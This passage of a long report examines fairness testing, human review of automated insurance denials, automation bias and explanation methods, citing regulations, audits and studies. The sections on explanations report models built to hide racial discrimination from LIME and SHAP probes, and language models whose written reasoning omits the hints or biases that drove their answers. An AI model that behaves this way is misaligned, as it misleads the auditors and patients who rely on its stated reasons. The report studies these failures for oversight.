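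Discrimination-free pricing satisfies neither demographic parity nor calibration within groups. Black drivers still pay $40 more than white drivers on average, because a larger share of them have low scores. Yet they pay $100 less than their claims cost, while white drivers pay $100 more than theirs. The insurer could lose business, because a rival with an ordinary model can offer drivers with better scores $886 instead of $900. The method also requires expected losses for each race, so an insurer without data on race has to rely on BIFSG here too.

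### New York's search for alternatives

New York's Department of Financial Services chose a looser procedure in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024. The letter explains how the department interprets existing law and does not create new rules. According to Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024), it covers underwriting and pricing but not claims, and it applies to AI systems whether or not they use external data.

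An insurer first checks whether its model or data has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similarly situated customers. If so, it looks for a legitimate explanation and changes the model if there is none. Even with a legitimate explanation, it must look for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs. If it finds one, it must adopt the alternative and test again. Otherwise, it repeats the search at least once a year.

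The insurer can infer race statistically, and the department does not expect it to collect new data. Debevoise points out that this is consistent with a 1964 ban on questions about race in insurers' forms.

The letter suggests several measures, which can give quite different impressions of the same result. For the life insurer with the six-point gap, the adverse impact ratio is 84% ÷ 90%, or 0.93, which looks close to equal. But the odds of a denial are 71% higher for Black applicants (an odds ratio of 1.71). The letter encourages insurers to use more than one measure, so an insurer that reports only the adverse impact ratio is probably not doing what the department intends.

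To search for alternatives, an insurer can build versions of its model that drop a variable, limit its effect or replace it with something closer to the actual risk. It then measures each version's accuracy and racial gap on data it did not use to build them. Suppose the auto insurer's model has a Gini coefficient of 0.30 and an average premium gap of $60. Dropping the credit score might lower the Gini to 0.25 and the gap to $10. Replacing the score with mileage and hard braking might give a Gini of 0.29 and a gap of $25. The insurer would struggle to justify rejecting the second alternative, but it has a better argument against the first, which sorts risks noticeably less well.

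The department does not specify how much accuracy insurers should give up for greater fairness. In its words, "It is up to insurers to determine the appropriate sufficiency thresholds." An insurer unwilling to give up any accuracy will seldom find an acceptable alternative.

Errors in the race labels also affect the search. If the insurer picks the version with the smallest gap between BIFSG-labeled groups, that version may mainly help people whose names and addresses suggest they are Black. Black customers labeled white may gain nothing, and the test would not show this.

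Insurers should test a system before they use it, at least once a year afterwards and after every material change. They keep the documentation and give it to the department on request. Examiners can therefore check an insurer's search for a better model, but outsiders can't see how often insurers find one.

### Car insurance in the District of Columbia

A regulator can also collect policy data from the whole market and measure the gap itself. The District of Columbia's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) did this for car insurance in its *Report on Market Conduct Examination*. The study used 2019 to 2021 data from 23 insurers, according to DISB's announcement of the draft (DISB 2024). ORCAA, an algorithm auditing firm that had also advised Colorado's Division of Insurance, used BIFSG to infer policyholders' race and gave each person the most probable label. The main analysis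 covered policies with one driver and one car.

White drivers paid $705 a year on average and Black drivers paid $1,031, a gap of $326. Hispanic drivers paid $849, and Asian and Pacific Islander drivers paid $722. ORCAA then used linear regression to account for driving record, age, vehicle age, coverage limits, earlier lapses in coverage and several other factors. The gap between Black and white drivers fell only to $271.

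The remaining $271 is not a measure of unfair discrimination. Insurers calculate premiums from rating plans that don't include race, so the difference must come from factors that the study had no data on or did not analyze. DISB had no data on credit scores, homeownership discounts or car values. It cites a 2007 federal study in which Black and Hispanic consumers were overrepresented among people with low credit-based insurance scores. An insurer could defend using these scores by showing that they predict losses, but DISB lacked the data to test that.

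Location probably doesn't explain the gap in the District, at least as a direct rating factor, because the District bans pricing by territory. The North Carolina study isolates location much better because it held credit, driving record and car constant. It found a gap of under $3 a month, compared with about $27 in the District. The figures come from different markets and levels of coverage, but they suggest that location alone would not produce a gap as large as the District's.

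DISB also compared premiums with losses on 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020.

| Inferred group | Average premium | Average loss | Losses per premium dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |

Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers, but their losses were 2.38 times as high. If insurers had charged them the same amount per dollar of losses as white drivers, their average premium would have been about $1,690, ignoring fixed costs. Black drivers therefore paid over $300 more than they would have under demographic parity and over $600 less than under calibration.

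DISB rejected the idea that race itself makes a driver riskier. It suggested that wealthier drivers may have better roads and safer parking, and may pay for small losses themselves instead of filing claims. These explanations are plausible, but the study had no data on income, roads or driving skill to test them.

Reactions split the same way. NAMIC, the insurers' trade association, called the methodology flawed and said the results did not support a finding of unfair discrimination. The Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024) called for changes in a market where the law requires every driver to buy insurance. NAMIC has the better case under the actuarial definition, since Black drivers' premiums were low relative to their losses. But that average does not show that each rating factor was justified, and no insurer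 told DISB that it had checked its factors for correlation with race before using them.

Some of the disparity may arise before a pricing model runs. Quotes from insurance agents were lower and had a smaller racial gap than quotes through other channels, but Black consumers were less likely to get one from an agent. Some stakeholders told DISB that agents may help customers find discounts. An insurer that tests only its pricing formula would not detect a disparity that arises this way.

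## Human review of adverse decisions

The law relies mainly on people for individual decisions, such as whether a plan should pay for a patient's knee operation, which comparisons between groups can't settle. Medicare and several states require a qualified professional to review a medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it. These rules apply only to health coverage, so they don't guarantee human review for a homeowner who loses her policy because of a roof score.

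### What the laws require

When a Medicare Advantage plan expects to deny all or part of a request as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health care professional must review the decision first. The reviewer needs a current and unrestricted license, according to FindLaw's *Organization determinations*. Under a 2023 rule, which Reed Smith says applies to coverage from January 2024, the reviewer must now have expertise suited to the service in question, according to Whiteford Taylor Preston's *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations*. CMS did not require the reviewer to share the treating doctor's specialty, so a general internist may still be able to review a request for stroke rehabilitation.

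In February 2024, CMS said that a plan may use an algorithm to assist with a decision but remains responsible for following the coverage rules, as the Heart Rhythm Society (2024) reported. The central limit, quoted by the Association of American Medical Colleges, is that a plan breaks the rules if its algorithm bases a decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, her doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes. A plan may forecast the length of a nursing stay, but it must reassess the patient before it stops paying. For example, it may end coverage on day 17 if it examines her records that day and finds that she no longer needs daily skilled care, but not because similar patients had left by then.

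California's Senate Bill 1120 of 2024 reserves decisions on medical necessity for licensed professionals, who must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Maryland's House Bill 820, Texas's Senate Bill 815 and Arizona's House Bill 2175 followed in 2025. Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139*, which the governor approved in June 2026, uses much of California's language.

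| | In force | Who reviews a denial | Limit on the software | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Jan. 2024 | Physician or other professional with suitable expertise | Can't replace an individual assessment | CMS audits, fines and enrollment freezes |
| California | Jan. 2025 | Physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | May not deny, delay or modify care on medical necessity | State inspections and penalties; a health plan's willful violation can be a crime |
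| Texas | Sept. 2025 | Under older law, staff directed by a physician | May not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Commissioner may audit the software's use at any time |
| Maryland | Oct. 2025 | Under older law, a physician or a panel with one | May not deny, delay or modify care | Commissioner may inspect the tool; insurer reviews it quarterly |
| Arizona | July 2026 | Insurer's medical director | Director may not rely solely on another source's recommendation | State insurance department |
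| Colorado | Jan. 2027 | Licensed clinician or other regulated professional competent in the clinical issue | Output may not be the sole basis for a denial | Disclosures to the state and audit logs; no penalty clause of its own |

Texas has the strictest wording, and under it a forecast that prompts a nurse to refer a case for denial might count as partly making the decision. An insurer would probably reply that the forecast is administrative support, which the Texas law permits. Arizona's law is more useful against batch denials because the medical director must review each one individually. It also applies whether or not the tool counts as AI, so Cigna's argument that PxDx is not AI would not matter there.

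Colorado's act is weaker because it does not expressly require the person reviewing a denial to open the patient's medical record. The software must take the patient's clinical history into account, and a competent professional must review and approve the denial. But a doctor who approves a denial after reading only the software's summary could argue that she has complied.

The act also borrows its definition of AI from a section that Senate Bill 26-189 had rewritten less than three weeks earlier. From January 2027, that section will define "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI. The new definition probably covers a fixed list of codes like PxDx's, but it excludes tools used solely to summarize, organize or route information for human review. An LLM that drafts the summary a doctor relies on could therefore be exempt from the act's requirements for audit logs and periodic accuracy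 reviews.

State laws of this kind mostly don't apply to employer plans that pay their own claims. The federal claims regulation requires those plans to consult a health care professional when a member appeals a denial based on medical judgment, but not before the first denial.

### A benchmark for meaningful review

Colorado's broader AI act, Senate Bill 26-189, has a more demanding definition, although the act exempts most insurers from its requirements. The Colorado General Assembly defined meaningful human review as review by a person who:

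1. has authority to approve, change or override the decision;
2. considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
3. has training in how to conduct the review;
4. does not default to the system's output;
5. has enough information to understand what the output is for, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

For the knee operation, the primary evidence would be the surgeon's notes and the scans. A reviewer of a nursing stay would need to know that the tool's forecast may be based on stays that insurers had already cut short. None of the health laws in the table requires reviewers to know about such limitations of the tool. The laws mostly address reviewers' credentials and, in California and Arizona, independent consideration of the case.

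The health laws are stronger on timing because they require human review before a denial takes effect. SB 26-189 provides it afterwards, on request and only "to the extent commercially reasonable." Violations of SB 26-189 can cost up to $20,000 each, according to the National Law Review, but companies usually get 60 days to fix the problem first.

The state's rules cover the reviewer's independence in more detail. In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law required, where feasible, a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. The draft barred upper management from steering the reviewer and required the company to protect the reviewer from retaliation. It also barred the use of automated decision-making technology to assist in the review. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article on hiring,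 reports that the attorney general adopted rules on November 19 that keep the bar on AI assistance. Enforcement is on hold until two weeks after a judge rules in xAI's lawsuit.

California's privacy regulations use a shorter test for human involvement than Colorado's. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The test has no equivalent of Colorado's fourth element, so it doesn't directly address a reviewer who goes through the file and then accepts whatever the software recommended.

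### How review becomes nominal

Cigna had licensed doctors sign its PxDx denials. ProPublica's article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) quotes a former Cigna doctor: "We literally click and submit." ProPublica reported roughly 300,000 denials over two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, these took about 100 hours to sign. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken about 25,000 hours, the work of about 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

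Cigna answered that the system speeds up payment to doctors. It also argued that the services are cheap, which is partly persuasive because five minutes of a doctor's time may be a large part of the price of a vitamin D test. But a low price is a reason to pay the claim or ask the doctor's office to check the code, not to treat a signature as a medical judgment. According to ProPublica, the doctors had the authority to overrule the software but did not look at the primary evidence.

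Ross and Herman (2023) reported for STAT, in *UnitedHealth Pushed Employees to Follow an Algorithm to Cut Off Medicare Patients' Rehab Care*, that naviHealth managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the number of days forecast by the nH Predict algorithm, and narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. On a 17-day forecast, 1% is about four hours. Even if the target applied to an employee's whole caseload, someone with 20 such patients would have a margin of only 3.4 days across 340 forecast days. One patient who needed another week would put the employee over the limit unless others left early.

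UnitedHealth replied that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need and that physicians make all denials. STAT reported that managers judge coordinators by the difference between forecast and actual stays, though a company might also track that difference only to check its forecasts' accuracy. If the report is right, coordinators have a reason to make stays match the forecasts. They can do so without denying anything themselves, by referring a case to a physician instead of approving more days. The physician may review each referred file conscientiously and still never see that similar patients with shorter forecasts would have been referred sooner.

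### Experiments with wrong recommendations

Even reviewers who have enough time and no target to meet can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers measure this bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had been trained in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got advice without errors, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

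*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), a larger American experiment, tested whether explanations help. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, but a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. An insurer that adds explanations to its software shouldn't assume that reviewers will catch the software's mistakes.

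Expertise offers more protection against wrong AI recommendations, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced readers gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. These results support laws that require relevant clinical expertise, but they also suggest that a license and long experience won't make a reviewer independent of the software.

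Not every experiment finds that people defer more to machines than to other people. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants, whose work is closer to claims handling than a radiologist's is. The civil servants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. They may have been warier of algorithms because a scandal over one used in childcare benefits had recently made news in the Netherlands. Or people may defer to recommendations from any source, in which case a nurse's draft denial could influence a medical director as much as a computer's.

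These results are good evidence that reviewers will miss some wrong recommendations, but weak evidence about how many an insurer's reviewers would miss. The medical experiments used diagnoses or image ratings, with far more planted errors than a working system should make. A medical director at an insurer has written coverage criteria to check and can ask for missing records, which may help her catch mistakes. But she may also face a long queue and an employer that saves money on denials, and if a patient she wrongly denied doesn't appeal, she rarely learns of the mistake. There seem to be no published trials with insurers' own reviewers.

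### Safeguards that researchers have tested

An insurer can limit the software's influence by having reviewers record a judgment before they see its output. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong.

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice can still be misled by it. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in images before and after seeing AI advice. Overall accuracy improved, but wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of 7%. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) compared AI-first and doctor-first review in a trial with 70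 doctors. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the doctor did, against 75% with conventional resources. The trial measured accuracy with a generally helpful system, so it provides little evidence about how doctors handle the AI's mistakes.

For an insurer, the best reason to have reviewers make a judgment before they see the software's output may be that it leaves a record. If a doctor first approves a stay and changes her answer after seeing the forecast, an auditor can find the case and ask why. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) included an option under which a judgment recorded before the output was available could help show that the software had not materially influenced the decision.

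Keeping the AI's output on file may also make reviewers more careful. *Can Incorrect Artificial Intelligence (AI) Results Impact Radiologists, and If So, What Can We Do About It?* (Bernstein et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which six radiologists read chest X-rays. Without AI, they missed 2.7% of a set of abnormal cases. When the AI wrongly called those cases normal, they missed 33% if they thought its result would be deleted and 20.7% if they thought it would stay in the patient's file. A study with only six readers is too small to prove that record-keeping works, but it gives reason for a larger trial. It also suggests that Colorado's audit logs could help even before a regulator reads them, if reviewers know about them.

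### Safeguards without trials in insurance

The most obvious response to the Cigna case is to limit workload. At five minutes a file, a doctor can review 96 files in an eight-hour day, so an insurer that reports 2,000 medical denials per doctor per day has not reviewed them individually. Longer review times are weaker evidence, because a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else. The direct evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but appeared to make its effects worse. Under Colorado's adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, a relevant factor is whether the decision-maker had the time "reasonably necessary" for an independent review.

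An insurer can also require a minimum of evidence for each denial, for example by blocking the denial until the reviewer has opened the medical record and cited the passage showing that the claim fails the coverage rule. That would prevent reviewers from denying claims in batches without opening the files. It would help less when the software supplies the passage, since a reviewer could copy the citation without looking for evidence in the patient's favor. It would be better to require the reviewer to note the strongest evidence for approval as well.

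Insurers could monitor how often reviewers override the software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* argues that regulators should ask whether a reviewer can override a recommendation, not how often she does. Frequent agreement does prove little by itself, because a very accurate tool should seldom need correcting, but the same is true of a power to override that reviewers never use. In the earlier example of an LLM that flags 135 of 1,000 requests, 45 of the flags are wrong. A careful reviewer would reverse about a third of the flags, so an override rate of 2% would be alarming. The same rate would be reasonable for a tool whose flags are right 98% of the time. An insurer therefore needs an independent estimate of the tool's accuracy before it can interpret the rate. It should not set a quota for overrides, since reviewers could meet one by reversing denials of the least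 expensive requests.

An insurer could measure review more directly by planting test files in the normal queue. Each file would have a known correct answer and a wrong software recommendation, and the insurer would count how many the reviewers catch. This would also answer an objection in Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are often unable to provide the oversight that such policies expect, which can make a flawed algorithm look safer than it is. He wants institutions to show that oversight works before they rely on it, which an insurer could not do if it had never tested its reviewers with wrong recommendations, however qualified they were.

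Many insurers already favor a different arrangement, in which software approves requests automatically and only a person can deny one. Colorado's new health law expressly allows expedited approvals. Patients with straightforward requests get a faster answer, and mistaken approvals cost the insurer money but don't deprive patients of care. However, reviewers know that the software did not approve any of the files they receive, which could make them suspicious of those files. Denials rose in UnitedHealthcare's 2021 test of such a model. The company cited overlooked evidence, but reviewers' suspicion could instead explain the rise. An insurer could tell these explanations apart by sending reviewers an unmarked, random mix of flagged requests and requests that the software would have approved.

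## Notices and explanations

Even a careful reviewer will miss some wrong decisions, and the people affected can contest them only if they know enough about them. An insurer can tell a customer that it used AI, why it decided against her, and what would change the result, though few rules require all three. For example, a health plan that refuses a knee operation might disclose that software screened the request, that the file contained no record of physical therapy, or that it will approve the operation if the surgeon documents six weeks of therapy.

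### What insurers must tell people

| Rule | That the insurer used AI | Why it decided as it did | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | No | Only which agency supplied the report | No |
| State laws on credit-based decisions | No | Often up to four main factors | No |
| ERISA and the Affordable Care Act | No | Specific reasons and the plan terms behind them | Any missing material the claim needs |
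| Medicare Advantage prior authorization | No | A specific reason | Not expressly |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes | Not in the statute, but in draft rules | In draft rules, any missing information |

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when an insurer refuses, cancels or charges more for a policy because of a consumer report, such as a credit report. Under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (govinfo), the insurer must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the customer that she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors. The notice can be oral. In *Section 615(a) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, an informal Federal Trade Commission staff letter, Isaac (1998) explained that insurers don't have to give specific reasons or identify the items that counted against the applicant, so she has to find any mistake in her credit file herself.

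Congress later added a duty to disclose the credit score used in an adverse decision, along with the key factors that lowered it. But the act defines a credit score as one that lenders use to predict credit behavior, so an insurer can argue that the duty doesn't cover a credit-based insurance score. The FTC's guidance for insurers, last edited in January 2025, does not list the score among what a notice must include.

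The act also doesn't require notice to some people who pay more because of their credit. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an insurer owes a new applicant a notice only if she would have paid less had it ignored her credit. An applicant with average credit may therefore receive no notice, even though excellent credit would have lowered her price. A roof score from aerial photographs may fall outside the act altogether, because it describes a building and the vendor may not be a consumer reporting agency. Lenders must disclose the nature of such outside information on request, but that provision applies only to credit, not insurance.

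Many states require more when insurers use credit information. The main template is the *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2002) from NCOIL, an organization of state insurance legislators, which readopted it in November 2025. Oklahoma's law, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Adverse action based upon credit information*, requires clear and specific reasons, including up to four primary factors. The consumer group CEJ (2009) objected that the model act's notices lacked substantive content, partly because insurers could use standard industry wording. A phrase like "too many recent inquiries" identifies a factor but not which inquiries counted or how much they cost the consumer. NCOIL's draft *Insurance Transparency Model* (2022) would have raised the limit to ten factors and extended it to other external consumer data.

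Health plans must explain denials in more detail. Under the federal claims regulation for ERISA plans, a denial letter must give the specific reasons, cite the plan terms, describe any further material the claim needs and explain why it is needed. If the plan relied on an internal guideline or a clinical judgment, the letter must explain that guideline or judgment or offer an explanation free of charge. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended these duties to most individual policies and added a requirement to state the denial code, its meaning and any standard the insurer applied. None of these provisions requires the letter to mention software.

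Since January 1, 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have also had to give the doctor or hospital a specific reason whenever they deny prior authorization for anything other than a drug. CMS adopted this requirement in 2024. Patients already had a right to a written notice with reasons, but the doctor is usually better able to notice, for example, that a scan is missing from the file.

Colorado's SB 26-189, which exempts most insurers, takes nearly the opposite approach. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a company must describe the decision and the role automated technology played in it, and explain the customer's rights under the act. The act does not expressly require the company to give reasons for the decision. The notice required before a decision can be a prominent link on a website, which gives a customer very little information about her own case.

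The Colorado Department of Law tried to fill the gap in its August draft rules. A company would have to give the principal reasons for a decision, disclose any score behind them, identify inferences and the data they came from, and state what information was missing. A company that could not explain how its system influenced the decision would not comply. One sample notice tells a homeowner that an automated system denied her claim because of her earlier claims and the likelihood, inferred from her location, that she would file more. Those would be questionable reasons to refuse a claim, since payment normally depends on whether the policy covers the loss, but the notice would let her know what to challenge. The department says it does not endorse the criteria in its examples.

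### How software assigns reasons

An insurer using an additive points system can compute the reasons for a decision by comparing the points a customer received for each feature with the points she could have received. This doesn't work for boosted trees, where no feature has a fixed number of points. A common alternative is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it into a tool called SHAP.

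Suppose a driver with good credit and a clean record pays $1,000. Poor credit alone raises the premium to $1,200, risky driving alone raises it to $1,100, and both together raise it to $1,500. The two features cost $200 and $100 separately, so the remaining $200 arises only when they occur together. To divide the whole $500 increase, the software adds the features in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

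φ(i) = sum over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is any set of features that doesn't include feature *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in that set, and *v* is the premium when only the features in the set are present. With two features, each order has a weight of one half:

credit: ½ × ($1,200 − $1,000) + ½ × ($1,500 − $1,100) = $300

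driving: ½ × ($1,100 − $1,000) + ½ × ($1,500 − $1,200) = $200

The two amounts add up to $500, and each feature has received half of the joint $200. The argument for this split is that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a particular list of fairness conditions, including that interchangeable features get equal shares. But those conditions are a choice, and the insurer could instead divide the joint $200 in proportion to the separate effects. Credit would then account for $333 and driving for $167, with the same premiums.

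The amounts also depend on which group of drivers the insurer uses for comparison, so an explanation that omits the group leaves out part of the calculation. If the insurer compares this driver with careful drivers who have poor credit, the starting premium is $1,200. Credit then adds nothing to the premium, and driving adds $300.

Ranking variables by the amount each adds to a premium can misidentify the "principal reasons" for the price. Suppose a model contains three variables based on the same late payment, and each adds $90, while high mileage adds $100. Mileage will top the list even though the late payment added $270. An insurer can avoid this by grouping related variables before ranking them.

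### What the driver could change

The driver in the example might read the $300 as what she would save by repairing her credit. She would save $400, because her premium would fall from $1,500 to $1,100. Improving her driving record instead would save her $300, not $200, and doing both would save her $500, not $700.

A counterfactual explanation answers the driver's question directly by describing a change that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. The software looks for the smallest change to a person's data that produces the desired outcome. If the driver can afford $1,150, it will recommend improving her credit. If she can afford $1,250, either improvement is enough, and which one the software recommends depends on how its designers compare a year of careful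 driving with a year of paying down debt.

The search can also produce useless advice, such as to be ten years older. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) pointed out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that changing one feature in real life often changes others. A driver who takes a second job to pay off her debts may drive more miles and drive at night. The insurer may also have replaced its model by the time she renews, so it is safer to tell her "you would have paid $1,100" than "you will pay $1,100."

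Counterfactuals probably suit medical claims better, because coverage rules often consist of separate conditions. A surgeon who reads "We would have approved this operation if the file had documented six weeks of physical therapy" knows what to send. The patient can also work out which of two problems she has, which she could not do from the bare reason "not medically necessary". If she had the therapy and the record is missing, she can correct the file today. If she never had it, she has to start therapy or argue that the rule should not apply to her.

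### Testing explanations against the model

An explanation is faithful if the features it names drove the output, and stable if nearly identical cases get similar explanations. Researchers can test faithfulness by building a model for which they know which features drive the output.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) showed that a model can be built to hide discrimination from two tools used to explain its decisions. Both tools probe a model by feeding it many artificial records. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real records but ignored race on records that looked artificial. The explanations could then point to a harmless feature, though the method worked more consistently against LIME than against SHAP. These models were deliberately deceptive, so the study doesn't show that ordinary insurers' explanations are wrong. But an examiner can't clear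 a model of using race or a proxy just because race is absent from the explanations.

Explanations can also mislead even when no one intends to deceive. In *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2024), Huang and Marques-Silva constructed simple classifiers in which a feature irrelevant to the prediction received a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. Their examples show that this failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in insurance models. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared several popular explanation methods on the same predictions and found they often disagreed about the most important features. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered this problem in their work, and they generally had no principled way to resolve it. An insurer could therefore choose the method that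 gives the least embarrassing reasons.

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found that tiny changes in the input could alter an explanation considerably while barely changing the prediction. An insurer might therefore give different reasons to two neighbors with almost the same record and premium. It can check for this before sending any letters by making small changes to a sample of files and counting how often the listed reasons change.

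### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write a fluent reason for a denial that had no influence on the decision. Researchers test for this by changing the input and, if the answer changes, checking whether the model's explanation mentions what they changed. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

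Two other experiments are closer to insurance. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) altered individual facts in medical questions and found that some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen job applicants. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points by race or gender, but the models' written reasoning gave no sign of it. Newer models have since replaced those used in all three studies, so the exact rates may no longer hold. No one seems to have published tests of this kind on denial letters.

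How much an unfaithful reason matters depends on what the reader wants to find out. A patient needs to know the plan's grounds for refusing to pay. If the letter cites a lack of required therapy, she can check that against her records and the coverage rule, whatever happened inside the model. An examiner looking for bias needs the real cause, which a letter citing valid grounds could leave out. For example, the software might search for missing documents more strictly in some patients' files than in others.

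If a denial letter cites missing therapy, the insurer can test that reason by adding a record of therapy to a copy of the file and running the software again. If the software still recommends a denial, the missing therapy was not the whole explanation. This doesn't prove that the letter was false, because the request may have failed two conditions, but the letter should then have listed both.

### Whether explanations help people

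The inspector general of the US health department reported in *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns About Service and Payment Denials* (2018) that CMS had cited 45% of the contracts it audited in 2015 for sending patients incomplete or incorrect denial letters. A patient who is given an incorrect reason for a denial may send evidence that doesn't address the actual one. The 45% figure predates the current rules, and it measures the share of contracts with a violation, not the share of letters with errors.

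Even accurate letters may be unclear. In a 2023 survey by the health-policy organization KFF, about three in ten insured adults found it difficult to understand their explanation of benefits, the statement that shows what a plan paid and why. The survey relied on people's own reports of difficulty. A stricter test would require them to identify the reason for a denial and choose evidence that could rebut it.

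People can prefer one kind of explanation even when it doesn't help them predict a system's decisions any better than another. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Counterfactual explanations improved the volunteers' predictions compared with no explanation, but no more than causal explanations did. The volunteers still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. An insurer that chose its letters by customer satisfaction might therefore favor counterfactuals without making its decisions any easier to predict than causal explanations would.

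An explanation may increase trust even if it has no content. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019), a small study, found that empty explanations produced about as much trust in a nutrition app as real ones. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023), a larger study of loan decisions with 267 participants, found that explanations and a chance to contest the decision both made the process seem fairer. It measured only perceptions, so it can't show whether anyone would have corrected a wrong decision.

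More detail can even make errors harder to find. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) with about 3,800 participants, who mostly estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. Patients who have been denied coverage differ from these participants because they know their own medical history and have a strong reason to look for mistakes. Still, the result is a good argument against sending every patient a chart of 40 Shapley values.

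There is better evidence that simpler letters lead people to act. Bhargava and Manoli worked with the US tax agency to send different letters to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit (*Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, 2015). Simpler letters, and letters that displayed the size of the benefit, led substantially more people to claim. Contesting a denial is harder than claiming a credit that the government has already offered, so the effect on how many people contest denials could be smaller.

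Little is known about whether explanations help patients win appeals. An insurer or regulator could test this by randomly sending some patients the usual denial letter and others a letter that also lists the missing evidence. Independent clinicians would review a sample of the denials to determine which were wrong. The better letter would be the one that got more wrong denials corrected. Counting only appeals would be misleading, because a letter could also encourage appeals against correct denials.

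### Trade secrets and the individual file

Businesses object that detailed notices would expose their models. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. He asked Colorado to let companies describe their data sources by category instead of naming them, and to require companies to disclose the categories of data behind a score but not the score itself.

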